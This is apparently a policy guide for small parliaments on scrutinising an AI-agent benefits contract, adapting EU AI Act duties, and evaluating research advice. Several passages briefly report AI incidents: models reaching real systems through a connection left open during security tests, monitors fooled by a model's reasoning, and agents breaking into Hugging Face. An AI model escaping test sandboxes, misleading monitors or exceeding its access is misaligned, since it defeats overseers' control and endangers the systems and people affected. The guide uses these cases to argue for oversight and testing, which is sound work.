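Suppose the government of an island with 100,000 people wants AI agents to process applications for benefits and licences. The agents would read 20,000 applications a year, check them against government records, approve or refuse them, and order payments. The contract would cost 400,000 euros a year for three years. A committee receives the contract six weeks before the vote and asks its shared unit for an assessment.

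The table gives the work in person-days. "Others" are benefits officials, invited experts and outside reviewers. The last column is for a committee that has only one week.

| Step | Weeks | Unit | Local contact | Others | Total | With one week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree the question with government and opposition | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Read the contract and collect local facts | 1–3 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
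| Review published evidence on the model | 1–2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Question the vendor | 1–4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Test the system on past applications | 3–4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Hear experts | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Write the options paper | 4–5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Outside review and replies | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Brief members and finish the paper | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **28** | **11** | **8** | **47** | **11** |

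The unit's 28 days would use almost a third of the 88 days that each parliament had in the earlier worked budget. At that budget's cost per day, they would cost about 19,000 euros, or 1.6% of the contract price. The local contact has eleven days of work, but someone released for one day a week would have only six days to do it, so the clerk would need to free that person for about two days a week.

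In the first week, the committee chair and a senior opposition member agree on a question, such as "Should parliament approve this contract, and on what conditions?" The director sorts the smaller questions this raises by whether they concern the model, the island or the rules, and sends the local ones to the contact. The contact asks the benefits office how many applications it refuses, how long they take, how often appeals succeed, and which databases the agents could change.

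Meanwhile the technical analyst reads the model's system card and any independent tests of it, and a colleague checks the notes. The company selling the service may not have built the model, so the unit might need answers from two companies. Its letter should go out in the first week, with a deadline at the end of the third:

- Which model does the service use, and can you change it without our consent?
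- Who has tested the whole service, as opposed to the model, and may we see the full results?
- Did the model show signs of recognising those tests?
- Which of our systems can the agents read, and which can they change?
- What physically or technically stops them from reaching anything else, and who has checked it?
- Who can stop the agents, how quickly, and what happens to half-finished applications?
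- Which incidents have you had with this service, and how soon would you tell us about a new one?
- Who keeps the logs, for how long, and may our auditor read them without asking you?
- Who pays if an agent wrongly refuses a benefit or sends money to the wrong person?
- How do we get our data back if we leave?

If the vendor does not answer a question, the paper should list it as unanswered. For example, if a company wants access to every benefit record but will not disclose who reads the logs, members can decide how much that refusal matters.

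The small test is the most valuable part of the work, because nobody else will run it. The benefits office picks 300 closed applications at random and removes the names. The agents process them on a copy of the system. Two officials then mark the agents' decisions, mixed with ones that colleagues made, without knowing which are which. Marking 300 applications at six minutes each takes the two officials four working days between them. Before the test, somebody other than the vendor should confirm that the copy has no connection to live records or the internet. Anthropic's models reached real systems because a company that built security exercises for Anthropic had left such a connection open by mistake.

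An agent that makes no errors in a test could still make many in use. If a test of *n* cases finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true error rate is about 3/*n*. With 300 cases that is 1%, or 200 wrong decisions a year out of 20,000. If only 30 of the 300 applicants spoke the island's minority language, the limit for speakers of that language is 10%. Members should also see how often officials make mistakes, since an agent that is wrong in 2% of cases may be no worse than the present system. Its mistakes could be harder to contain, though, because one fault in a model can affect every similar application at once.

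Four experts are enough for a half-day meeting in the fourth week. One should be a caseworker who deals with difficult applications, and another should come from an association that helps claimants. The unit could ask a researcher from an independent evaluator to join by video, along with an official from a government that already uses agents in its benefits office. That official can often tell the committee more than a vendor can. The vendor and the ministry should have a separate session, so that the caseworker can speak freely.

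The options paper needs four pages. The first gives the question, who asked it, who paid for the work and what the contract would do. The second sets out the findings, with the source and date of each, and separates what the unit measured on the island from what others found abroad. The options fill the third page. The fourth lists unanswered questions, the points on which experts disagreed and the vendor's reply. In this example, the third page might look like this:

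| Option | Cost | What members would accept | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | Nothing new | Present delays and errors continue | Reconsider next year |
| Approve as drafted | 1.2 million euros over three years | Possible errors that nobody sees until an appeal | Whatever the exit clause allows |
| Try it on licence renewals for six months, with an official approving each decision | 60,000 euros, plus 250 hours of officials' time | A later decision on benefits, and perhaps a higher price | Let the trial end |
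| Approve, but have an official check every decision | 1.2 million euros, plus about one full-time post | Smaller savings, and officials who may stop reading carefully | Exit clause, with trained staff still in place |

The 250 hours assume 3,000 renewals at five minutes each. Checking all 20,000 applications would take about 1,670 hours a year, roughly one post, and a vendor's forecast of savings may well have left out that time. Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma that applies to this table, in which acting too early can lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed. A trial reduces both risks but has drawbacks of its own, and the paper should not present it as the obvious choice.

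### When there is only one week

If the committee has only a week, it should skip the test on past applications, the experts' meeting and the outside reviewers. Two analysts and the contact could share the remaining eleven days of work. They would read the contract, the system card and the best independent report, call two experts, and write a two-page paper. A colleague who did not write the paper should still read it, even if only for an hour.

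The contract deserves the most time, because its terms will bind the government for three years and members can still change them before the vote. The vendor's answers will probably be incomplete, so the analysts should limit their letter to questions about the model, the systems the agents can change, the power to stop them and the exit clause. They could also make the missing test a condition of payment, with nothing due until the agents have processed 300 past applications to the auditor's satisfaction.

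The two pages should begin with what the unit did not check, so that nobody mistakes them for a full assessment. They should also list postponing the vote as an option. If a minister replies that the vendor's price expires on Friday, the analysts can ask the company whether the price would really change, since vendors often set such deadlines.

### Using AI tools to do the research

An analyst with 28 days will want to use AI to read and summarise documents. Parliaments seem to have published very few measurements of how well this works. IPU advice for smaller parliaments recommends quick demonstrations, working groups and rules borrowed from similar parliaments. These steps may help to persuade members, but the advice includes no figures on accuracy or time.

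The closest test took place in Australia in 2024, when the corporate regulator, ASIC, had Llama 2 and its own staff summarise five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors who did not know which summaries were which gave the staff 81% and the model 47%. Llama 2 came out in 2023 and current models are far better, so the scores are no guide to what a parliament would get today. The method is still good, and a unit could repeat the test in a few days with its own documents.

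Reported time savings can be hard to verify. In late 2024 the British government gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants for three months, and they estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day on average. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated the tool separately and found no robust evidence that it had made staff more productive.

Checking an AI-generated summary takes up much of the time the tool saves. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to summarise a long report and an AI tool produces a draft in ten minutes. If the draft has 20 factual claims and each takes four minutes to check against the original, the analyst saves half an hour. Skipping the checks would save nearly two hours, and analysts will be most tempted to do so in the week before a vote.

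Professional investigators have run into the same difficulty. Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the analysis of about 1,300 very long records to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. When their software could not reliably tell two kinds of activity apart, they reported them as one category, which is a sensible habit for any analyst. Anthropic used an AI search to find its first three incidents, and the search missed the records that contained the fourth. Omissions like this are harder to notice than false statements because there is no sentence to check. An analyst who asks an AI tool to find every liability clause in a contract should therefore also search for "liability" by hand.

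AI tools can also repeat the errors of the systems they examine. Anthropic tested whether new monitors, which use AI to read a model's reasoning, would have caught its incidents. The monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A vendor's brochure could similarly mislead a summarising tool that repeats the company's explanations as findings.

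If the unit uses a company's chatbot to assess that company's contract, it may reveal its draft questions to the company, and perhaps a rival bidder's terms. The chatbot may also describe its maker's products too favorably, which an analyst would find hard to prove. The unit should use another company's model for such work and keep confidential contracts out of online services. Running a slightly weaker, downloadable model on the unit's own computer avoids sending the documents anywhere.

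A unit could collect its own evidence from its first ten papers. Each analyst would record the minutes spent using the tool, the minutes spent checking, and every error a colleague found before publication. Ten papers are too few for a precise error rate, but they would show whether checking takes more time than drafting with the tool saves. Member parliaments could use the figures when they write rules for their own staff.

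## Adopting, adapting or declining a larger regime's AI rules

A committee that has assessed one AI contract may decide that it wants a law to cover future ones. Few small legislatures have drafters to spare, so members soon look for an existing law to borrow. The usual candidate is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. It has 113 articles, and one chapter places duties on the companies that develop general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents.

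### Parliaments that have no choice

The EU AI Act applies directly in Malta and Luxembourg, whose parliaments could object when national parliaments reviewed the draft. EU law also binds Åland, a self-governing Finnish region of about 30,000 people, but not Greenland or the Faroe Islands. Iceland and Liechtenstein adopt most of the EU's single-market law through the European Economic Area. Barbados, Nauru and the Isle of Man can copy as much or as little of the Act as they like.

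A parliament bound by EU law can scrutinise only how its government carries out the EU AI Act, but it still has some decisions to make, such as who enforces the rules and with how many staff. Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Law implementing AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689)* describes the bill that reached Luxembourg's Chamber of Deputies in December 2024. The bill would make the data protection commission the default regulator, assign finance and media to the regulators of those sectors, and set fines.

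Analysts can help with such a bill quickly. Ireland's government published its bill on 19 June 2026, and *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026), a digest by the parliament's researchers, is dated 23 June. According to the IPU, an Irish committee had already recommended in December 2025 that the government strengthen the regulators who would have to apply the Act.

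For frontier models, national regulators in the EU have little to do. The European Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, as the Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, confirms in the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. National regulators mostly deal with the systems that companies and ministries build on those models. The Omnibus contains some useful provisions for small members:

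- Several countries may share a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator supervises companies while they test AI systems before selling them. Every member needs access to one by 2 August 2027.
- A national regulator that suspects a breach in a system under the Commission's control can ask the Commission's AI Office to look into it, and the office must say within four months whether it will act.
- A country can call on the EU's panel of scientific experts, at the same rates that the Commission pays.

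A member of the Maltese parliament could ask the government whether it plans to use any of these. Basic preparations have been slow across the EU. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission who their single point of contact was (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

### The case for copying

Copying a larger regime's rules saves scarce drafting time. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Drafting law in the age of AI* (2026) describes a chronic shortage of legislative drafters in the Caribbean and the hope that AI tools could relieve it. The Commonwealth Association of Legislative Counsel, which represents drafters, has discussed the idea at at least two conferences. But many Caribbean laws are hard to find online, so a drafting tool would have far more European and American text to draw on than local text. A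 busy drafter who used one would probably still be led towards a foreign law.

Companies also prefer one set of rules. A developer that already keeps documents for the EU can send the same ones to Barbados with almost no extra work, but it might ignore a separate Barbadian form or stop selling there. No small state has much leverage alone. The regional AI task force, CAITF (2026), wrote in its final report that AI is spreading amid "profound structural asymmetry". A small state whose law matches the EU's can ask companies for what they have already agreed to give the EU.

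Market access is a weaker reason to copy the EU's AI Act than it was to copy its data protection law. The EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose data protection laws it judges adequate. Jersey, Guernsey, the Isle of Man and the Faroe Islands all have that status, which is worth a lot to their banks and other businesses. The AI Act has no similar scheme. A software company in Barbados that wants customers in Germany has to meet all the EU's rules, even if Barbados copies them into its own law.

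### What a copy brings with it

The Act depends on someone being able to enforce it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them, and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's unit for evaluating models has only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and Niue could not staff even a unit of that size. A developer with no office or bank account on an island could also refuse to pay the fine.

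An unenforced duty can do harm. Members may believe they have dealt with a danger, and a minister can point to the law when someone asks about a particular system. Honest local firms may spend money on compliance while foreign ones ignore the rules.

Other clauses deal with things that don't happen on the island. The Act bans social scoring, for example, which few island governments plan to do. Such a ban takes time to debate but requires little afterwards. It may be worth keeping where it restrains the government itself, because an official is much easier to hold to account than a foreign company. A ban aimed at companies that have never operated in the country is less useful.

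The copy will also go out of date. The EU's rules for high-risk systems, which include AI that decides on public benefits, were due to start in August 2026. The Omnibus delayed them until December 2027 because the technical standards and the bodies that check products against them were not ready, according to the website *Digital Omnibus on AI*. An island that had copied the 2024 text, dates included, would now require checks that nobody in Europe could yet carry out. Its copy would also lack two bans that the Omnibus added, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent and on AI that makes child abuse material.

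A drafter can avoid this by referring to the EU Act "as amended from time to time", but EU amendments would then change the island's law without a vote in its parliament, which some constitutions may not allow. If the island instead copies a fixed version and sets a date by which parliament must review it, parliament decides whether to adopt later amendments.

### How much American states copy

The best evidence on legislative copying comes from the United States, where 50 state legislatures with very different resources often pass laws on the same subject. In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, Jansa, Hansen and Gray (2018) collected nearly 400 bills on 12 policies that spread between 1982 and 2014, including laws that let parents safely hand over a newborn and laws on the use of force in self-defence.

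They measured copying with cosine similarity, which plagiarism software also uses. The method counts how often each word appears in two texts, treats the counts as two lists of numbers, A and B, and calculates

similarity = (A₁B₁ + A₂B₂ + …) ÷ (√(A₁² + A₂² + …) × √(B₁² + B₂² + …))

Jansa and colleagues rescaled their similarity measure so that 100 means the same words in the same proportions and 0 means no words in common. They compared each new law with every earlier state's law on the subject and kept the highest score. They then used a two-stage statistical model, because a state first decides whether to pass a law and only then how much to borrow. Without the first stage, the comparison would ignore differences between the states that pass a given law and those that don't.

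Legislatures with fewer resources copied more. The table shows how far apart the model puts the two ends of each scale.

| Measure | Lowest state | Highest state | Difference in similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of staff, session length and pay | New Hampshire | California | 20.7 points |
| Staff spending per legislator | New Hampshire | California | 26.2 points |
| Days in session over two years | Wyoming, 40 | New York, 458 | 12.5 points |
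| Legislators' pay | New Mexico, nothing | California, 213,000 dollars | 14.9 points |

Using another index of the same three things, the gap between New Hampshire and California fell to 14 points. An extra 100,000 dollars of staff spending per legislator went with a score 4.8 points lower. (The manuscript puts California's staff spending at 5.5 million dollars per legislator, but the 26-point difference fits a figure of about 550,000.)

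These three resources tend to go together, so Jansa and colleagues put all three in one model. Staff spending still mattered, at 3.9 points per 100,000 dollars, while session length and pay did not. But their data violated one of the model's statistical assumptions, and when they used a method that does not rely on it, the staff effect stayed about the same size but was no longer statistically significant. The finding that poorly resourced legislatures copy more is therefore fairly solid, but it is plausible and unproven that they do so because they lack staff.

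Ready-made bills from outside groups raised similarity by about nine points. Garrett and Jansa described an earlier study for LSE (2015) in which legislators working on two issues drew on interest groups' bills more than on other states' experience. A clerk who receives a finished AI bill should therefore find out who wrote the first draft and who paid for it, since it may have come from a vendor or a donor's consultant.

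The similarity scores can't show whether a copied law works badly. When Florida's self-defence law reached Oklahoma, the two texts scored 88 out of 100 for similarity, yet Oklahoma had extended legal protection to people who use deadly force at work. A one-sentence edit can change a law's effect more than pages of new wording, so a committee should judge a borrowed bill by whether someone changed the clauses that needed changing.

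In two other cases, legislators borrowed text without checking it carefully enough. Missouri's governor vetoed a bill in 2014 because it cited the wrong federal statute. Legislators had copied the mistake from a model bill by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group. Indiana combined provisions that South Carolina and Texas had already passed. Together they gave businesses room to discriminate against gay and transgender customers, and the legislature soon had to amend the law. Legislators copying the EU's text could easily make similar mistakes, because it refers constantly to other EU laws and to its own annexes.

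American states also have much more in common with one another than an island has with the EU. They share a federal constitution, and even the smallest has a court system and a staffed attorney general's office. Wyoming's legislature counts as small, but the state's population of under 600,000 is about fifty times Nauru's.

### Model laws for small states

A model law is a statute that several jurisdictions can enact with few changes. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms, ran three regional projects to write such laws between 2008 and 2013 with European development money. One served the Caribbean, one the Pacific and one sub-Saharan Africa, according to Bazzanella (2013). In the planned cycle, each region would agree on model texts, countries would put them into national law, and someone would monitor the results and update the texts.

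The Caribbean project is the best documented. From early 2011 its staff helped governments turn the model texts into bills. *National transposition*, from Saint Vincent and the Grenadines' Ministry of Foreign Affairs, explains that the staff had to customise the texts for each country because the countries' legislation was at different stages.

The results of drafting help are harder to find. ITU's *Key Performance Indicator (KPI)*, a table from October 2013, lists 43 pieces of drafting help, 40 for eight countries and three for the Eastern Caribbean's shared telecoms regulator. All eight countries received help with cybercrime law, and five with privacy law. The table marks all 43 as 100% complete, but it measures only whether the help was completed, so a bill that a minister shelved counts the same as one that parliament passed.

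Jamaica, one of the five countries that received help with privacy law, passed a data protection act in 2020. The act took full effect in December 2023, ten years after the ITU marked the work as finished. Barbados passed its act in 2019. By then the EU had replaced its own data protection law, so any model text from 2013 needed rewriting.

There is even less evidence of enforcement. The ITU texts also covered the liability of internet companies for what their users post. Stanford CIS, a law school centre that tracks such rules, knew of no Caribbean court that had heard a case on this liability. The laws may have deterred people, or companies may have settled quietly, but it is just as likely that nobody used the laws. It is hard to find even a count of the resulting laws in the Pacific.

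Any organisation that offers a small parliament a model AI law should be able to list the countries that enacted its last one, what they changed, and at least one case in which someone enforced it. If it can't, the parliament may still find the text useful as a checklist.

### The first AI laws in small jurisdictions

Most small jurisdictions that want an AI law are still preparing one. *Innovation Ministry to Establish a National AI Committee* (Bethel, 2026) reported in June that the Bahamas' innovation minister, Sebastian Bastian, had announced a committee to draft the country's first AI law, with a permanent AI authority to follow. The Bahamas has a population of about 400,000 and will have to find staff for the authority before it can make much use of its powers.

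The EU's influence shows in the wording of the Cayman Islands' debate on AI law. The Cayman Islands Parliament's *Parliamentary Question No. 83* (2026) records that on 6 March Dwayne Seymour, a member of parliament, asked when an AI act would safeguard the "health, safety and fundamental rights" of every Caymanian. The EU uses the same three terms for the aims of its AI Act. Premier André Ebanks replied that the government aimed to have a draft framework. The Cayman Independent's *AI regulatory recommendations under consideration by taskforce* (2026) reports that the framework could be in place by mid-2027, depending on a task force and on open questions about data protection, healthcare and accountability. Answering those questions first is sensible. In Europe, "fundamental rights" refers to an EU charter, so a Caymanian drafter would have to refer instead to the bill of rights in the territory's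 own constitution.

Neither government had published a bill at that stage, so it is too early to say how closely the two laws will follow the EU's. A common Caribbean text is also possible. CARICOM's trade ministers endorsed a regional AI policy roadmap on 18 June 2026, according to CPA UK. The roadmap is not a statute, but a regional drafting team could use it as the starting point for one bill for a dozen countries.

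Legislators in the United States have tried something similar. From 2023, members of many state legislatures compared AI bills in a working group led by Connecticut state senator James Maroney. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in May 2024. A related Connecticut bill failed the same month, Virginia's governor vetoed another in March 2025, and Colorado then postponed the start of its law. Joint drafting gave legislators with little staff a serious text to work from, but they still had to argue with their own governors and local businesses.

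### A clause-by-clause procedure

A parliament that is free to choose does not have to take or refuse a foreign law whole. It can go through the text one clause at a time and give each clause one of four outcomes:

- **Adopt:** keep the substance and change only names and cross-references.
- **Recognise:** let another regulator do the checking, and give its finding a legal effect at home.
- **Adapt:** keep the aim, but change who has to act or what happens if they don't.
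- **Leave out.**

Caribbean countries already use recognition for medicines. A regional office checks that a drug is the same one a larger regulator approved, which takes far less work than repeating the clinical trials. For AI, the equivalent is checking that a model is the same version the larger regulator approved.

Three people can do most of the work: a drafter, the official who would enforce the law, and someone who knows how ministries use AI. They answer four questions about each clause.

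1. Does anyone in the country, or anyone selling to it, do what the clause regulates, or seem likely to within three years? If not, leave the clause out, unless it restrains the government itself.
2. Does another regulator have the power and the staff to check this, and would the country learn the result? If so, recognise the finding.
3. Can a named official check it in the working days available, and impose a consequence that the company would notice? If not, look for someone within reach who could carry the duty, such as a ministry or a supplier, and adapt the clause. If there is nobody, leave it out.
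4. Do the words work with the country's own laws and courts? If they do, adopt the clause. Otherwise adapt it.

This would take the three about a week and a half, at half an hour for each of the EU Act's 113 articles. For every clause they keep, they should write down the name of the official responsible for it, the number of days a year it will take, and the date on which parliament will review it. If no official will take responsibility for a clause, they should probably drop it.

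After the last clause, they should check the map of AI systems that the government uses and mark each serious risk that no clause covers. This step is easy to overlook, because nothing in a foreign law shows what it leaves out.

### Seven duties on an island with one officer

Suppose the island from the earlier benefits example wants to apply the EU's rules on general-purpose models. It has one data protection officer, who works 220 days a year and spends 190 of them on existing duties, leaving 30 for AI. Five foreign companies supply the models that people on the island use, and each releases one major new model a year.

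The procedure should start from the current text. The Omnibus amended Articles 50 and 56 but not Articles 51 to 55, which set out the duties on model developers and still stand as the EU passed them in 2024. They are also unchanged in the Commission's consolidated version, dated 27 July 2026.

The days in the table are rough guesses, but an island could replace them with its own.

| EU duty | Days a year if copied | Outcome | Days a year afterwards |
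|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a technical file for regulators | 50 | Leave out | 0 |
| Inform companies that build on the model | 15 | Adapt | 8 |
| Have a copyright policy | 15 | Leave out | 0 |
| Appoint a local representative | 5 | Leave out | 0 |
| Test the most powerful models, reduce their risks and secure them | 100 | Recognise | 4 |
| Report serious incidents | 20 | Adapt | 6 |
| Keep companies' documents confidential | 2 | Adopt | 2 |
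| **Total** | **207** | | **20** |

**The technical file.** The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers to record how they trained and tested a model and to show the file to regulators who ask for it. The officer could demand the files but would need ten days to read each one and might not understand the test results. The island loses little by leaving this duty out, since the Commission can ask for the same files. The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

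A developer must also explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it. On the island, the company selling the benefits system receives this explanation, but the ministry buying the system does not. The adapted clause would require any supplier to a public body to pass on what the developer told it before receiving the first payment. The officer would need eight days a year for this, at two days for each of four contracts.

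The EU's duty exempts developers that publish a model openly, including its weights (the numbers that make it work), unless the model poses a "systemic risk". So a local firm that builds on a small downloadable model may have no documents to pass on. In that case, the clause should require the firm to test the product and hand over the results.

The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets firms that build on a model report its developer for not giving them what the law requires. It is uncertain whether the Commission would act for a firm that sells only on a distant island, but asking takes only an email.

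The EU requires AI developers to have a policy for complying with "Union law on copyright", and in particular for respecting the rights that authors have reserved under a 2019 EU directive. If the island copied this clause word for word, its officer would have to enforce European copyright law. Local musicians may well want protection from AI companies, but parliament would first have to amend the island's own copyright act. The EU also makes developers publish a summary of their training content, which anyone on the island can read, so the island needs no such clause of its own.

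Developers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there who keeps the technical file for ten years and answers the AI Office's questions, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Companies will accept many requirements to reach the EU's roughly 450 million people, but on an island of 100,000, some developers would ignore this one and others might withdraw. The island needs answers mainly when something goes wrong with a public service, and the contract for that service can name a person to give them.

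Developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. They must reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and intrusion, and test them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. The law presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. The Commission can change that number without a new law, but an island that copied the number into its own law would need a vote to match each change.

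Nobody on the island can check any of this, so the island should rely on those who can. The clause might read: "If the European Commission restricts or withdraws a model, public bodies shall stop using it within 30 days, unless the minister gives parliament written reasons." The officer would check for new decisions once a month. The exception matters because the Commission may act for reasons that don't apply on the island, or when stopping would leave people without their benefits.

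Recognition has a serious limit because the Commission is still gathering information, and its findings could take years. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November. The law should therefore state that a model is not approved just because the EU has not acted against it, and the benefits office should still run its own test on past applications. The island could also list other regulators whose restrictions count, so that it does not depend on one unit of 36 people.

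**Incidents.** Developers of these models must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national regulators. They would not have to report to an island outside the EU. Even the EU may learn of incidents late. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to 高.

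Under a copied clause, five distant companies would have to report everything to one officer. The adapted clause would require the supplier of any public service to tell the ministry and the officer within three days about an incident that affects that service, and to pass on any warning from the model's developer. If the supplier failed to report, the ministry could withhold payment, a penalty the island can actually impose. The table assumes three such reports a year, at two days each.

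**Confidentiality.** The EU's regulators must protect the trade secrets in documents they receive under these rules. If the island adopted the same duty, it would bind the island's own officials, and the island's courts could enforce it. Companies and foreign regulators are far more likely to share documents with a country that has such a law. The drafter would only have to replace the reference to Article 78, the EU's confidentiality rule, with the island's own rule on official secrets.

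The seven outcomes do little about the island's biggest risk. The rules on general-purpose models deal with the companies that make them, but the people most likely to suffer are applicants whom an AI agent wrongly refuses. In the EU, the high-risk rules will protect these applicants, but those rules now start in December 2027. Without waiting for them, the island could write three short clauses of its own: every ministry must list its AI systems, a supplier may not change the model without the ministry's consent, and anyone refused a benefit can have an official decide the case from scratch. The benefits office would handle the appeals, and checking the lists might take the officer five days. That brings the total to 25 days out of 30, and one bad incident could easily use up the other five.

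## Checking whether members use the advice and scrutiny improves

An options paper on the island's benefits contract is likely to change the contract only if a member requests the paper, it arrives before the vote, a member uses it, and the ministry or the company responds. A parliament that knows which of these steps usually fails can fix that step instead of arguing about whether its shared unit is any good.

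### One number for each link

In the table, a technology decision is any bill, budget line or contract that comes before members and brings software or AI into public services. The baseline covers the two years before the unit opens.

| Link | What to count each year | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| A member asks | Requests to the unit | Technology questions that members put to the clerk or library |
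| The paper arrives in time | Papers that reach members at least three working days before the vote or hearing | Technology decisions on which members had independent written analysis three days ahead |
| A member uses it | Papers that a member uses in a speech, question, amendment or committee report within six months | Technology decisions on which a member cited a source other than the ministry or vendor |
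| Somebody has to answer | Questions arising from a paper that get a specific answer within 30 days | Technology questions that got a specific answer within 30 days |
| The decision changes | Decisions whose final text differs from the government's first version on a point that a paper raised | Technology decisions whose text changed before approval |

Each parliament's contact should collect the baseline before the unit starts work, because nobody will remember later which contracts members had questioned. Reviewing ten past decisions at half a day each would take a week. Without a baseline, the unit could also be credited with changes members were already making. If members had changed three contracts out of ten without any analysts, three out of ten a year later would show no improvement.

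Members of small chambers settle a lot in conversation, which leaves no record, so the contact should telephone whoever asked for each paper and count it as used if the member can describe a specific use, such as raising a clause with the minister. The test for a minister's answer should be stricter. An offer to show a member a contract in confidence, like the one Malta's minister made, would not count.

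The number of decisions changed should never become a target. If a paper shows that the hospital software is sound and members approve the contract unchanged, the paper has been useful. Analysts whose budget depended on the number of changes would soon find fault with good contracts.

### What trials have measured

The strongest evidence on whether outside help changes how legislators use research comes from the United States. In *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 96 congressional offices either to the Research-to-Policy Collaboration programme or to a comparison group that received only publicly available material. Staff asked each office in the programme what it needed to know about child and family policy, then matched it with trained researchers who could write briefs, testify or comment on draft bills.

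About six months later, staff in the programme's offices rated research 7% more valuable for understanding issues than the comparison group did. They did not rate it more valuable for making specific decisions, or for defending or attacking existing proposals. All the offices together had introduced 405 bills on children and families, and 108 of them contained research language, such as references to studies or calls for new ones. The proportion of offices that introduced a bill with research language was 23.3% higher in the programme's group.

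This is good evidence about the third link of the chain, but the trial counted a bill that only calls for a study the same as one based on the findings of fifty studies. It did not measure votes, answers from the executive or the quality of the resulting laws.

An earlier pilot shows why a parliament should count requests and uses separately. Ten congressional offices made 79 requests, about eight each, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*. *Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy* reports that the pilot lasted 230 days and that the most common requests were for reviews of prevention programmes (37%) and summaries of a problem's causes (23%). The programme's designers still concluded that the pilot had not shown any improvement in the use of research, so they ran the larger trial, according to *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers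 and Policymakers Together* in Issues in Science and Technology.

Emails can change what legislators write in public. Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, sent up to 75 short emails about research to 3,034 state legislators on health committees during the pandemic, and none to another 1,016. Those who received them published 24% more social media posts about COVID-19 that contained research language, but 31% fewer posts about creating or sharing new knowledge. These word counts don't show whether the emails changed how members voted.

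Who delivers the advice matters. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports an experiment with 81 members of a state's lower house and 16 bills on veterans' affairs. A member of the legislature's own staff briefed some of them in person, and a well-connected campaigner gave others the same information. Unbriefed members put their names to a bill 16.3% of the time, compared with 13.5% after the campaigner's briefings and 26.7% after the staff member's. The staff member happened to be assigned more popular bills, and adjusting for this reduced the gain from the staff member's briefings to about four percentage points. In three further experiments, lobbyists' emails had no detectable effect.

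Members may see analysts from a shared unit abroad as outsiders, so it would be safer for the contact or the clerk to present each paper in person, with the analyst joining by video to answer questions.

### What parliaments outside the United States have learned

Kenny, Rose and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Research in the UK Parliament*, surveyed or interviewed 157 people. Of the 85 who were asked whether research was useful in their work and answered, 83 said yes. A small parliament can skip that question, since almost everyone agrees. Only 11 of the 85 were members of the House of Commons, and only three members answered a question about how often they consulted research.

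The interviews and four case studies are more informative. The researchers followed two committees and two bills, watched meetings that are normally closed, and checked where the written evidence came from. Charities supplied far more of it than universities did, and people criticised academic work for arriving too late or not at all. Members used research to question the government and to learn about a subject, but also to support views they already held and to score points. The third indicator will count all of these uses, so a high figure does not show that members changed their minds.

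Some of the researchers worked for the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, whose work the study was meant to inform. The office used the findings to shape its strategy and now has a unit that connects academics with parliamentary staff, according to the University of Reading's *Expertise welcome in policy making but gaps between what academics are giving*. An internal evaluation can help an office improve, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to close it.

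Britain also paid for the most detailed evaluation of research support in lower-income parliaments. Vogel and Punton (2018), in *Final Evaluation of the Building Capacity to Use Research Evidence (BCURE) Programme*, checked the results in Kenya and Zimbabwe step by step. In Kenya the programme trained and mentored 11 parliamentary researchers and sent two of them to the British parliamentary office for a month, at 6,500 pounds each. Those two then introduced peer review, brief templates and quality checks, which colleagues who had not taken the course also adopted.

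The evidence weakened with every step along the chain:

- Strong evidence that Kenyan researchers had new skills and were still applying them after the programme ended.
- Some evidence that their papers were better and that members valued them more.
- No evidence that parliament had put more money into research.
- No evidence that decisions or oversight across parliament had improved.

Vogel and Punton blamed much of the gap on politics, because members had little incentive to challenge the government. Kenya's parliament had also approved guidelines on using evidence, but nobody was using the guidelines yet, so a parliament should count how often its rules are used as well as record their adoption. In Zimbabwe, larger donor programmes were training the same staff, so the evaluators could credit very little to this programme. A contact who collects a baseline should therefore also note other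 changes, such as a new Speaker, an election or another donor's project.

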